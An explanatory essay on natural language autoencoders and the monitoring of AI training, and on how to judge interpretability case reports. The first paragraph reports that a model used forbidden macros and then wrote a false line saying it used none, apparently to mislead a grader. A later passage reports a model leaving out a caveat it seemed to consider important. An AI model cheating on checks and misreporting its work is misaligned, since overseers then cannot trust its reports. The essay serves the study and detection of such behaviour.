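Sometimes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) adds only a possible motive to what is already visible. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros and added a line to its script saying it had used none. Anyone reading the script could see both the violation and the false statement. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model meant the line to mislead a grader. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an account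 for general readers, uses stronger wording, saying that NLAs "revealed" this model's thoughts about avoiding detection in a case of cheating. "Suggested" is safer because NLAs are known to invent details.

### Why the case reports have no comparison group

Anthropic has also used these tools to review many conversations at once. *Section 4b*, a third party's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a system that sampled conversations during training and flagged those in which latents for concepts such as deception were unusually active. Such a system could catch misbehavior that someone reading the text would miss. Anthropic would have to compare the system's flags with those of a text-only monitor to find out how often this happens.

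The procedure in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 can't provide that comparison, because its AI investigator used an NLA to examine conversations that behavioral monitoring had already flagged. Among other things, the investigator reported cases where the model seemed to consider a caveat important but left it out of the answer. Such findings may better explain known problems, but they can't show how many problems the monitoring missed.

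Case reports also tend to leave out failures. Suppose an NLA points to the right cause in 5 investigations out of 100 and to a wrong one in 20. A report of only the five successes would look as impressive as one about a tool that is right 90 times. Karvonen and colleagues note that system cards present most interpretability examples with caveats about how far to trust them. All the assessments described here also come from Anthropic, which developed the NLAs it used.

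A developer could test a tool by randomly assigning strange answers to investigators with and without it, then counting how many of each group's explanations hold up. If an explanation attributes the answer to something in the prompt, CHIVE's edits could check it. The pipeline is easy to reuse. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applied it to 4,000 prompts on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, to produce training data. If an explanation attributes the answer to the training data, a search like the one that explained the Russian answers could check it. Explanations that involve an unspoken belief, such as the model's suspicion that it is being tested, are much harder to score because there is no record to check them against.
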